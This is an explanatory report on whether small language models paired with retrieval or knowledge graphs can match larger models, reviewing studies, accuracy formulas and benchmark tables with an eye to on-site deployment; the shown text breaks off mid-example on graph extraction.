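# Can smaller language models with structured retrieval match larger ones, and what does this mean for local deployment?

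## Small models, retrieval and what counts as a match

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next and appending it. A chatbot's answer is a continuation of the user's question. The computation uses the model's parameters, which are numbers that developers adjust during training until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Model size usually means the number of parameters, so an "8B" model has 8 billion. A model with about 14 billion or fewer counts as small because it can run on one workstation. The largest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, have more than a trillion. Most commercial developers do not publish their models' parameter counts.

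Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces how much a language model has to rely on its parameters. A search program finds text or records relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. If that made up for most of what a small model lacks, a hospital or a law firm could keep the model, the search program and the documents on its own machines and send nothing to an outside company. A number of papers report that small models with retrieval match or approach large ones. How strongly these results support local deployment depends on what the large model was given in each comparison.

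### What size buys

A model's parameters hold both skills and facts, which behave differently as models improve. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) classes reasoning, parsing and following instructions as skills, which developers keep fitting into fewer parameters, to the point where a 7B model from 2026 equals a 70B model from 2023 on common benchmarks. The year a particular student hacking contest began is a fact, and a model cannot work it out by reasoning if its parameters don't store it.

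To measure how much factual knowledge models store, Li asked them 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. On that trend, a 70B model would score about 15 points higher than an 8B model. At a given size, release date made almost no difference to accuracy, so a newer 8B model reasons better than an old one but recalls roughly as much. Published estimates of storage range from 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which would give an 8B model 2 to 4 gigabytes at most.

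This result partly reflects how Li chose the questions. Li graded them using six models of increasing size and discarded any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which builds in some dependence on size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used no such filter and found the same trend. They asked 16 models, from 1B to 405B, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against library catalogues. Scores rose with the logarithms of the parameter count and of the number of scholarly works on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough for a workstation, averaged 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

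Topic matters as much as model size for local deployment. A company's maintenance logs or a clinic's patient notes do not appear in public training text, so before retrieval, a very large model should answer questions about them about as poorly as a small one.

### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, often of one or two hundred words, and builds an index of them. The older kind of index lists the words in each passage, and the standard scoring rule, BM25, favours passages that share rare words with the question. The newer kind, dense retrieval, uses a small neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can find a passage about "heart attack" for a question about "myocardial infarction", which a word index may miss.

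When a user asks a question, the search program scores the passages for relevance and keeps the best few. Many systems then reorder these with a slower, more accurate model. The program adds the remaining passages to the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model generates its answer.

Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, ran such a pipeline over as many as 264 million web pages. For each question it fetched ten documents, cut them into overlapping chunks, reordered the chunks and passed eight to the model. One test question asked which soft drink uses the slogan "Obey your thirst". From a store of about 88 million pages, the search returned a passage that quotes the slogan and names Sprite, so the model only had to pick out the name. The model's parameters never change. Replacing a document in the store changes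 what the next answer can draw on, which is a large part of the appeal for anyone whose documents change weekly.

Running text is an awkward store when an answer depends on facts from several places. The alternative is structured knowledge, whose basic unit is the triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Take an invented factory:

- (Fan 2, supplies, Dry Room A)
- (Dry Room A, has humidity limit, 5%)
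- (Dry Room A, contains, Coating Line 1)

Triples that share entities join into a network called a knowledge graph. A program can find the humidity limit that applies to Fan 2 in two hops, from the fan to the room and from the room to its limit, even if the two facts came from different manuals. An ontology describes the kinds of things the graph may contain. Here it would specify that fans and rooms are different kinds of thing, that "supplies" runs from a fan to a room, and that each room has exactly one humidity limit. With those rules, a program can reject the triple (Dry Room A, supplies, Fan 2) as malformed or flag a room whose limit nobody has entered.

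The model can receive such facts as lines of text in the prompt, or it can query the graph. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a real case similar to the invented one, with an ontology of a single low-humidity air-handling plant. A program turns the ontology into text for the prompt, and a fixed safety layer checks every command the model issues. The paper also gives the usual reason for doing this on site with open-weight models, which is that operators often keep plant data inside their own network.

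### An accounting of accuracy

Four quantities are enough to say where a system with retrieval gets its right answers:

accuracy = K·r + (1 − K)·C·U

K is the share of questions the model answers correctly without retrieval. Of those, r is the share it still gets right once passages are in the prompt, since added text can distract a model from an answer it already had. Of the remaining questions, 1 − K, the coverage C is the share for which the retrieved material contains the answer. The utilisation U is the share of covered questions that the model then answers correctly. The split into known and unknown questions comes from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), which weighs gains and losses from retrieval with an equation of the same form.

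The following numbers are invented, to show how the parts combine.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| K, known without retrieval | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| r, known answers that survive | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C, coverage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| U, utilisation | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy without retrieval | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 0.61 | 0.76 |

With retrieval, the small model scores 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.611, and the large one scores 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.764. Retrieval adds 46 points to the small model's score and 36 to the large one's, which narrows the gap from 25 points to 15. Better search alone would not close the remaining gap, because even with perfect coverage the scores would be 0.73 and 0.86. At the original coverage, the small model would need a utilisation of about 0.93 to match the large one.

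If the questions concern private documents that neither model saw in training, K is zero for both and accuracy is C·U. The hypothetical models then score 0.56 and 0.64, which halves the gap again. The remaining gap comes entirely from how well each model uses the retrieved text.

The formula assumes equal coverage for both models, which favors the large one, because the questions a large model cannot answer unaided tend to be more obscure, and the store may well cover those less thoroughly. It also counts every uncovered question as a failure, although a passage can help without containing the answer. Published measurements cannot always be used in the formula directly. Ning and colleagues, for example, compute coverage over all questions, while the formula uses coverage over only those the model cannot answer unaided.

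The value of r especially needs checking. In Pandey's tests, models of 1.5B to 7B still gave the right answer with retrieval on only 36% to 58% of the questions they had got right without it. When r is that low, a model that gains little on the questions it couldn't answer unaided can do worse with retrieval than without it.

### Four results that all go by the name of a match

A paper may report that a small model with retrieval matches a large one when the large model had no retrieval. The 0.61 against 0.40 in the invented example is a comparison of this kind. Such a result shows that a store of documents can substitute for memorised facts. It is useful to an office whose rules forbid uploading files, and whose staff therefore ask a commercial chatbot questions without including the files. An on-site model that can read the files may well be an improvement for them. The result is much less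 useful to anyone who is allowed to give the large model the same files.

Giving both models the same retrieval isolates the effect of the model itself, which in the example is the difference between 0.61 and 0.76. This comparison suits a buyer who will run everything on site anyway and wants to know what a larger model, which needs a more expensive machine, would add. Ning and colleagues made this comparison with five models of one family, using real Google queries from the Natural Questions benchmark. With the full store, exact match (the share of answers whose normalised wording equals a reference answer) was 25.1% at 0.6B, 34.9% at 4B and 37.7% at 14B, and the larger model led at every store size they tried. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?*, a 2026 study of assistants for scholarly work, similarly concludes that retrieval and model scale complement each other and are not interchangeable.

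The main finding of Ning and colleagues is that a 4B model can outperform an 8B model when the smaller model's retrieval store is twice as large, scoring 32.3% against 30.2%. With the same doubled store, the 8B model scores 33.4%, so the 4B model's lead in the first comparison depends on its larger store.

*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) makes a similar comparison using prompts. On one set of multi-hop questions, an 8B model scored 55.8% with a structured prompt and a compressed context, while a 70B model scored 48.8% with the ordinary prompt and context. With both aids, the 70B model scored 59.8%. The first result is useful to a team deciding whether to spend on engineering or hardware, since the aids raised the small model's score by 24 points and the large one's by only 11. It does not show that the two models are equally good, because the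 large model scores higher when both get the same aids.

The hardest comparison for an on-site system is with the best commercial model given the same documents in its prompt. The gap between the two is the accuracy lost by keeping data in the building. That gap reflects model size along with other differences, such as training methods and age, and it has to be measured again whenever a stronger commercial model comes out.

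*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory and engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA put 250 expert-written questions on laser fusion to a range of models. Google's open-weight Gemma 4, which the paper calls the smaller model without giving its size, scored 34.7 out of 100 without retrieval and 48.5 or 49.4 with it, depending on which of two search systems supplied the evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval and 63.9 or 64.5 with the same two systems.

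Retrieval cut the gap from about 28 points to 15, but Gemma 4 still scored below even the unaided GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than GPT-5.4, scoring 69.2 without retrieval. GPT-5.4 was also one of the three graders, though the graders did not know which model had written each answer, and the middle score counted. About half the questions require a calculation or a derivation, where retrieval helps less, so Gemma 4 might have done better on a test of plain fact-finding.

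The two search systems in the study differed by 0.94 points for Gemma 4, but with 250 questions, the 95% interval around that difference ran from −3.7 to +5.8. Two systems could score nearly the same on a test of this size even if one were several points better.

### RETRO and Atlas

The idea that a small model with a large database might match a much larger one predates current systems. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) presented RETRO, a 7.5B DeepMind model with a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). RETRO processes text 64 tokens at a time. For each stretch, a search program finds similar passages in the database, and extra layers in the model use them to help predict what follows. On the Pile, a varied collection of test texts, RETRO predicted text about as well as the 178B Jurassic-1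 and the still larger Gopher, and beat them on most of the subsets.

Retrieval also improved question answering. After further training, the model with retrieval scored 45.5% on Natural Questions, against 30.4% for a 7B model without it. The improvement in text prediction did not shrink as the model grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, an early hint in 2021 that a larger model with the same store would stay ahead. Part of the gain came from copying passages that overlapped with the test texts, an effect the paper measures. The store was also very large, with an index of 93 terabytes.

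Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) followed with *Atlas*, an 11B model from Meta that uses retrieval. After training on 64 examples, Atlas answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, against 39.6% for Google's 540B PaLM. PaLM had no retrieval and was given its examples only in the prompt, whereas Meta fine-tuned Atlas on its examples, so the comparison combines the effects of retrieval and fine-tuning. Atlas also did about as well as a larger model that had retrieved passages. With 15 examples it scored 38.7%, against 38.4% for the 280B Gopher supplied with passages from Google Search. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that require skill as well as facts, Atlas was well behind. It scored 47.9%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 67.5% for the 70B Chinchilla, neither of which used retrieval.

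In both RETRO and Atlas, the model learned to use retrieved text during pretraining. RETRO's search component stayed fixed, while the Atlas team trained its search component and language model together. Most current systems instead attach a separate search program to a finished model. An organisation can therefore download an open-weight model, connect it to its own files and later replace the model or the search program without changing the other. Ning and colleagues call this modular RAG and distinguish it from RETRO and Atlas for that reason.

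An experiment in the Atlas paper suggests that a language model may make poor use of retrieval if it wasn't trained with it early enough. With 64 training examples, a 3B model without retrieval answered 6.5% of Natural Questions correctly. Adding retrieval only at the final tuning stage raised this to 9.0%. Versions also trained with retrieved passages at an earlier stage scored between 40% and 45%, even when the search component was frozen. Izacard and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the language model learning to use and combine what it retrieves, which is U in the formula. Current small models have had far more training in following instructions about text in a prompt than the 2022 starting point had, so the 9% result doesn't predict how they would perform. But a downloaded model's utilisation still depends on how its developers trained it, and a better search program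 cannot improve it.

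## Whether small models find and use the right passages

Plain text passages are the simplest store to build, so they are the baseline that structured knowledge has to improve on. Two studies of how well small models use them reached opposite conclusions. Ning and colleagues found that a small model with more documents often matches a larger model with fewer. Pandey found that models of 7B and below rarely use the passages in their prompts, and that adding passages usually makes them lose more correct answers than they gain. In the formula accuracy = K·r + (1 − K)·C·U, Ning and colleagues raised the coverage C and accuracy rose with it, while Pandey tried to fix C at 1 and still measured a utilisation U of about 0.15 at best.

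### Documents in place of parameters

Ning and colleagues split their 264 million web documents into 12 shards of about 22 million each. They tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, starting with one shard and adding one at a time up to 12, while keeping the search method, prompt and number of passages the same. The questions came from three public sets: 1,769 Google queries from Natural Questions, 1,000 encyclopedic questions from TriviaQA, and 2,032 from WebQuestions, which draws on Google's search suggestions.

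To measure how many more documents a model needs to make up for having fewer parameters, they define a catch-up threshold, n*, as the smallest number of shards with which a model scores at least as well as the next larger model does with one shard. They score answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and a model needs to catch up on only one of the two.

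| Model | F1 on Natural Questions, 1 shard | F1, 12 shards | n* to the next size, Natural Questions | n*, TriviaQA | n*, WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.4 | 35.6 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 1.7B | 33.4 | 43.1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8B | 42.4 | 48.7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 14B | 44.3 | 50.4 | – | – | – |

On Natural Questions, the 0.6B model needed six shards to match the 1.7B model, and the 1.7B model needed three to match the 4B. From 4B upwards, doubling the store was enough. The threshold can be met by a small margin on one metric. On WebQuestions it is 1 for the 8B model, meaning that the 8B matched the 14B with no extra documents, but its exact match was 21.70% against 21.65%, and its F1 was slightly lower.

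The threshold also keeps the larger model fixed at one shard. When all models get 12 shards, every larger model in the table still beats every smaller one, but the gaps narrow. The 14B model's lead over the 4B model falls from 4.0 F1 points to 2.5, and its lead over the 0.6B model falls from 18.9 to 14.9. On questions of this kind, a 2.5-point lead may not justify a bigger machine.

Zhou, Ao and colleagues had earlier found the same flattening with older models, in *Inference Scaling Law for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They gave 50 retrieved Wikipedia documents to five OPT models, from 1.3B to 30B, and fitted the curve F1 = L − b·S^(−a), where S is the model's size and L is the level the score approaches as size grows. For Natural Questions, the fitted score rises from about 0.24 at 1.3B to about 0.27 at 30B, with L just under 0.30. OPT dates from 2022 and was not tuned to follow instructions,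 so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

Ning and colleagues counted a question as covered if one of the eight passages in the prompt contained the reference answer, and coverage rose as they added shards to the store. They then took the questions a model could not answer without retrieval, measured the share it got right with retrieval, and divided that share by coverage. This utilisation ratio stayed roughly flat as the store grew, so the gains came from retrieving the answer more often rather than from using the passages better. The ratio was highest, near 42%, for the 1.7B and 4B models. It was lower for the 14B model than for the 4B, but that may be partly an artefact of computing coverage over all questions, including the easy ones.

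The first few shards provided most of the benefit. Adding the first corrected between 16% and 21% of the questions a model had missed without retrieval, and adding the second corrected another 3% to 4%. Beyond about five shards, the improvements were too small to distinguish from noise. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The models it tested reached a median of 91% of their largest observed gain when the store held as many tokens as the model had parameters, and stores up to 20 times that size added little. On seven of its nine benchmarks, smaller models gained more from retrieval than larger ones.

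These findings all concern public knowledge. Ning and colleagues caution that their web documents probably overlap with the models' training data, and that the results may not carry over to collections that were not in that data.

### Passages that cost more than they add

Pandey tested five models from 360M to 8B on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The store held 500,000 passages of 100 words each. Each model first answered every question without passages, and Pandey used its answers to sort the questions into known and unknown for that model. The 7B model knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions.

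The models then answered again with retrieved passages. In one condition, a dense retriever supplied the passages. In another, called oracle retrieval, a program chose a passage that contained the answer and put it first in the prompt. This rules out retrieval errors, so the remaining errors should be reading errors. Pandey found an oracle passage for 756 of the 1,000 questions and computed the main results on those.

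| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known without passages | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown questions answered, dense retrieval | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions answered, oracle | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known answers lost, dense retrieval | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Known answers lost, oracle | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Net change in accuracy, dense retrieval | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
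| Net change in accuracy, oracle | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

The net change is the gain on unknown questions minus the loss on known ones. For the 7B model with dense retrieval, it is 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or 6.5 points gained and 9.5 lost. With oracle passages, it is 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, or a net gain of 4.2 points. Pandey calculates the oracle figure only for the 7B model, and the other two come from applying the same formula to the rates in the table. By these estimates, perfect retrieval would raise the 7B model's score by about four points, and ordinary retrieval would lower it by about three.

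Pandey classified the 2,588 wrong answers the models gave to oracle questions. At 7B, 61% of the wrong answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals, in which the model wrote that the context did not contain the answer. In other errors, the model picked the wrong name out of the passage, as when the 3B model answered "Liam Neeson" to the question of who directed *Schindler's List*. Rewording the prompt helped little. On a pilot set of 200 questions, the 3B model scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped. Without any passages, it scored 19.5%.

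### Why the two studies disagree

The four models Pandey ran locally used 4-bit quantization, which stores each parameter in 4 bits and loses some precision. That is probably not the main cause. Pandey also ran Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits on 200 Natural Questions queries, and its score fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with dense retrieval. However, Pandey did not run the oracle test at 16 bits, so there is no similar check on the 14.6% figure.

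Exact-match scoring explains a little more of the low scores. The 3B model answered a question about the capital of Australia with a full sentence naming Canberra and the year it was chosen, and the answer was marked wrong. Accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the 7B model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Small models seem especially prone to losing marks this way. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) found that their benchmark scores depended more on whether a task's format resembled their training data than on general reasoning ability. It also warns that a system whose prompts suit one small model may fail with another, which makes it less convenient to replace the model while leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

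The larger problem is the store and how Pandey chose the oracle passages from it. The 500,000 passages are about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title. Each Natural Questions answer comes from a particular Wikipedia article, so the store should contain the source article for roughly 2% of those questions. A HotpotQA question needs two articles, and the store should contain both for about one question in 2,500. Yet the program found an oracle passage for 75.6% of the questions. Other articles sometimes repeat a fact, but that seems unlikely to explain so high a rate.

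It could do so because it looked only for the answer string. For the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage containing the word "Denmark" would qualify, including one about a Danish football club. For HotpotQA, even a passage that states the answer usually supplies only one of the two facts needed to reach it. The dense retriever, which looks for passages that resemble the question, did far worse at finding the string. Pandey reports that its top five passages included the answer for 16.3% of questions. That average seems to include a third question set, PopQA, on which every search method scored zero. On the 1,000 questions actually used, the rate was 28.2% for Natural Questions and 20.8% for HotpotQA, an average of 24.5%.

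The gap between 24.5% and 75.6% has two possible explanations. The retriever may have missed two thirds of the useful passages, or many of the oracle passages may have been irrelevant to the question and the retriever was right to skip them. The 2% figure favours the second explanation. Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and checked by dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of them, which changed the results by at most one point. But this check would not reveal the problem if most of the passages were incidental.

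In one of Pandey's examples, a 3B model refused to name the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. If the passage only listed him among members of the House of Lords, the refusal was correct, because the model had been told to answer from the context. The 14.6% is therefore better read as a lower bound on how often a 7B model can use a passage that actually answers the question. Ning and colleagues also matched strings, so the 42% peak in their ratio is probably too low as well, though their passages had at least ranked highly for the question.

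The finding that small models lose answers on known questions is more reliable. These losses occur when a small model gets mostly irrelevant passages and is told to rely on them, which is realistic for any organisation whose document store doesn't cover what people ask. They matter most for an assistant that takes general questions as well as private ones. On purely private documents K is close to zero, so the model has few known answers to lose.

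### Tests with passages that do contain the support

HotpotQA allows a better test because it includes human annotations of the sentences that support each answer. Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) used them in *LMMR*, a study of how to choose evidence for very small models. For each of 7,405 questions, they assembled a pool of 30 paragraphs that included the annotated ones. A small reranking model, trained on 1,600 other questions, picked a first paragraph and then whichever second paragraph or sentence added the most to it, within a limit of 400 tokens. Given this selection, Qwen3.5-2B reached 46.0% exact match and Qwen3.5-4B reached 57.2%.

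These scores may include questions the models answered from memory, and Song and colleagues do not report a score without passages that would show how many. Pandey's 7B model answered 18.5% of its questions correctly without passages. If the 2B model also answered 18.5% from memory, more than half of its correct answers would still have come from the passages, which would show that it can use what it retrieves.

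Song and colleagues also give an example of how a small model's answer can change with the way its sources are presented. Asked which team Joe Buck's father broadcast for, the 2B model saw two full paragraphs, 235 tokens in all, and answered "Jack Buck", the father's name. When the same two sources were in the other order and the Joe Buck paragraph was cut to one sentence, it read 122 tokens and gave the right team. Shorter prompts also held up on average. A version of the reranker that could choose only whole paragraphs delivered complete support for 83% of questions. The version that could choose single sentences did so for only 73% and used about a quarter fewer tokens, but the two versions' exact-match scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. The shorter prompts apparently made up for the missing evidence.

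A 7B model with no special training can do much better still when the questions are easy. Caldas, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Specializing a Small Language Model for Closed-Domain Portuguese RAG*, tested one on 300 English questions about recent news, each with five documents from a search engine. It answered 96.3% correctly when all the documents were useful and 73.7% when four of the five did not contain the answer. They count a longer sentence as correct if it contains the right answer, and they too report no score without documents. The gap between this model and Pandey's 7B model is still very large, and differences in the passages and scoring seem a more likely cause than anything about 7B models in general.

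A model's generation also matters. *LMMR* used the Qwen3.5 family, while Pandey used the older Qwen2.5. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) reports that a model's family matters more than its size once a pipeline has prepared good context. A 9B model from a newer family can beat a 31B model from another. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 32B model scored slightly below the 9B, partly because larger models often gave broader answers.

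The measured effect can also depend on snippet length and how answers are scored. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), a reader given only the passage with the answer scored 31.0% exact match, and adding 19 hard distractors lowered that only to 29.5%. For a Qwen model, replacing the hard distractors with unrelated text did not improve exact match with 80-word snippets, but raised it by 4.5 points with 50-word snippets. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* found that smaller models gained more when measured by the likelihood they gave the right answer, but larger models gained more when they had to choose it over competing answers.

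Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes a protocol that would settle more of these disputes. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with retrieved passages, with the full set of candidate text, and with only the passages that annotators marked as support. The score of interest is the share of the possible benefit that a condition recovers:

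recovered share = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Here S_c is the score in the condition under test, S_no the score with no evidence and S_oracle the score with the annotated passages. Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieval, but without evidence one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. Retrieval added 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's, a difference that the final scores don't show. The ratio is meaningful only when the annotated passages improve the score. It can exceed 1 because annotators sometimes leave out neighbouring text that helps the model.

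Xia ran the protocol on five open-weight models from 8B to 24B. On the two multi-hop question sets, the models did better with all the candidate text in the prompt than with the passages a search program chose. In these tests, the search step was missing evidence the models could have used. Stronger search narrowed some of the gaps but did not close them. Xia's synthetic tests also showed a reading problem, because the models benefited less from the same evidence when it was in a long input than when it was given alone.

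Small models have trouble reading retrieved passages, but much less than Pandey's figures imply, and the trouble grows with the length of the prompt and the number of plausible wrong answers in it. A system can avoid the reading step by computing the answer beforehand, so that the model only has to state it. *Noēsis* (2026) reports that a 2B model reaches factual parity this way. Putting the facts in a graph does not solve the problem by itself, since Zarrinkia and colleagues report similar errors even when the graph context contains the answer.

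### Training a small model to read passages

Another remedy is to train the model to use retrieved passages. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning), an early version of this approach for current language models. Each training question comes with a set of documents, some of them irrelevant, and the model learns to answer from the useful ones. Pandey recommends this kind of training as one way to address the utilisation problem.

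Caldas and colleagues, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro and the research centre of the oil company Petrobras, tried a version of it on an industrial subject. They used 29 hand-written templates to turn facts from a knowledge graph of Brazilian petroleum geology into questions, answers and short passages in Portuguese. A typical question asks which basin an oil field is in. Each question came with the ten passages most similar to it, many of which were the same sentence about a different field. They trained a 7B model, Nous Hermes 2, on about 4,000 of these questions using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The training took 36 minutes on four graphics cards.

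On 300 held-out questions, with the same ten passages for every model, the trained 7B model answered 93.0% correctly. The untrained version scored 73.0%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 81.0% and the smaller GPT-4o Mini 68.0%. A small model that a company could run on its own machines therefore outperformed a commercial model given the same evidence. A breakdown by question type, with counts calculated from the published percentages, shows where the trained model did better.

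| Type of question | Questions | 7B untrained | 7B trained | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of one entity | 197 | 162 | 191 | 191 |
| One hop | 60 | 19 | 52 | 13 |
| One hop, collecting several answers | 13 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Several hops | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 300 | 219 | 279 | 243 |

The trained model's whole lead over GPT-4o comes from the 60 one-hop questions, of which GPT-4o missed 47. On the other 240, GPT-4o got 230 right and the trained model 227. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because GPT-4o answered every multi-hop question correctly. A likelier reason is that the one-hop templates expect a particular form of answer. Where a question has several distinct correct terms, the scoring requires all of them, and a model trained on hundreds of examples from the same templates has learned what to list. The test questions came from the same 29 templates as the training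 questions, so the result does not show how the model would do on questions that engineers phrase themselves.

Training was still useful on the simplest questions. The untrained 7B model missed 35 of 197 and the trained one missed 6, which matched GPT-4o. On the English news questions, training barely changed the model's score with clean documents (96.3% before, 95.9% after) and raised it from 73.7% to 76.1% when four of five documents were noise. A firm whose staff keep asking the same few kinds of question could benefit a lot from an hour of training. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current commercial models are considerably stronger, so the comparison would need repeating with one of them.

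Training seems to have hurt performance only on the 13 questions that require collecting several answers, and that is too few to be sure. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* reports compatible results on scholarly questions. Fine-tuning made its small models more robust to irrelevant passages, but model size remained a key factor for reasoning, especially on complex questions or unfamiliar subjects. The paper also reports that long, noisy contexts hurt the smaller models more.

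### What happens as the collection grows

Ning and colleagues improved their results by adding documents, because a new shard of the web brings in pages that answer questions the old shards could not. In two 2026 studies of organisational collections, adding documents made retrieval worse. Those collections contained every answer from the start, so the added documents could only compete with the right ones for retrieval.

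Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, tested retrieval on the 1,128 documents behind a Wyoming Department of Transportation chatbot, which include construction manuals, crash reports and budget plans. They took 32 questions whose answers lay in 16 known documents and added other documents at random. The share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 76% with 54 documents in the store to 28% with all 1,128. The share of answer-bearing documents with at least one passage in the top ten fell from 97.5% to 75%, so a model given those passages would see nothing from about a quarter of the documents it needed.

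The cause is partly an imbalance between kinds of document. Traffic and crash reports were 2% of the Wyoming documents but 35% of the passages, because they are so long. Retrieval was worst for small categories. For questions about the design manual, more than half of the top results came from other categories. Subedi and colleagues found the same pattern in collections from six other state transport departments.

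Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, ran a much larger version of the experiment. They asked 500 questions about a simulated company's wiki pages, chat threads, tickets and e-mail, and repeated the test at 28 collection sizes, from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The smallest collection included everything needed to answer the questions, along with misleading documents that, for instance, gave an outdated version of the right fact. Qwen3.6-27B wrote all the answers, so changes in the score come from the search. A language model judged the answers for correctness and completeness.

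| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | Model browsing the files | HippoRAG 2 (graph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 | 53.8 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 | 41.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 | – |

BM25, the old word-matching method, lost a third of its score, while dense retrieval started lower and lost half. Wang and colleagues think word matching did well because questions inside a company contain exact names and terms, and because the misleading documents resembled the right ones in meaning. BM25 still led when they paraphrased the questions. Their embedding model was small, at 0.6B parameters, and a better one might narrow the gap. On Pandey's Natural Questions queries, dense retrieval found the answer string nearly twice as often as BM25. People searching Google often don't know the words used on the page that answers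 their question, whereas employees often know the project name or part number. A local system can run both methods, since BM25 needs no neural network and very little hardware.

Searching only the relevant part of the collection helps less than one might hope. Subedi and colleagues restricted each Wyoming question to the category of documents that seemed relevant. The share of top-ten passages from the right category rose from 77% to as much as 86%, but no restricted system gave significantly more correct answers than a plain search of everything. On a mixed collection built from nine public sources, a 7B model picked the right source only a third of the time, and correct answers fell by 21.8 points. A softer version, which merges results from the likeliest categories with results from the whole collection, never did significantly worse than plain search and did 4.5 points better on the mixed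 collection. The Wyoming precision figures come from the chatbot's production setup, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers. On the mixed collection, the same 7B model both wrote and judged the answers, so small differences there deserve little weight.

Letting the model search repeatedly can also help, but this seems to depend on the model's size. The browsing system in the table opens folders, searches for strings and reads files one at a time, and it did poorly at full scale because it could no longer find the right place to start. When Wang and colleagues gave the same 27B model a BM25 search tool instead, it scored 69.4 at full scale on a sample of 150 questions, against 54.8 for a single BM25 search. Smaller models seem to do worse with repeated search. Subedi and colleagues found that a 7B model answered 24.5% of the Wyoming questions correctly with a repeated-search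 loop and 33.5% with a single search followed by a single answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* found that small local models did substantially worse inside Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic designed around its own large models, than with a fixed pipeline that prepared the context for them.

The last column of the table shows the first direct test of structure against plain text. HippoRAG 2 uses a language model to extract triples from every passage and then searches the resulting graph. At every collection size for which Wang and colleagues built it, it beat dense retrieval but trailed BM25, by 8.5 points at the smallest size and 14 at 131,876 documents. They did not build it for larger collections because of the cost of extracting triples.

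## Building structured knowledge on site

Systems like HippoRAG 2 run a language model over every document before anyone asks a question. For an organisation that wants to keep its documents on site, the model's location matters as well as its cost.

### From a sentence to a graph

Many current systems follow the pattern of GraphRAG, which Microsoft published in 2024. A program splits the documents into chunks, and a language model goes over each chunk twice, first to list the entities and then to list the relations between them (Huang, Zhang and Xiao, 2025, *KET-RAG*). The model also writes a short description of each entity and relation.

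Take an invented sentence from a manual for the factory used as an example earlier: "Fan 2 supplies Dry Room A, which must stay below 5% humidity while Coating Line 1 is running." The first pass should find Fan 2, Dry Room A and Coating Line 1. The second should produce:

- (Fan 2, supplies, Dry Room A)
- (Dry Room A, has humidity limit, 5%)

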